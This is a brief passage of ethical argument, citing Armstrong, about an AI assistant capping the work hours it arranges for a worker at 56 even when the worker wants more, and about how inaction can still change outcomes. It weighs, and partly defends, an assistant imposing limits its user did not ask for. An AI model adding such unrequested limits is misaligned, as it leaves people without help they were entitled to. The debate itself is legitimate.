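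A limit on what the assistant does is easier to defend than a claim that 60 hours is worse than 56. The assistant can stop at 56 without saying that the worker is wrong to want more. Unlike a veto by the original person, the limit leaves the worker free to accept the next block themselves. As Armstrong admits, it also favours the status quo, even when the worker would have been better off with more hours. But declining to act doesn't always preserve the status quo. If the contract adds four hours each month unless someone objects, the worker's hours will rise to 80 if the assistant does nothing.
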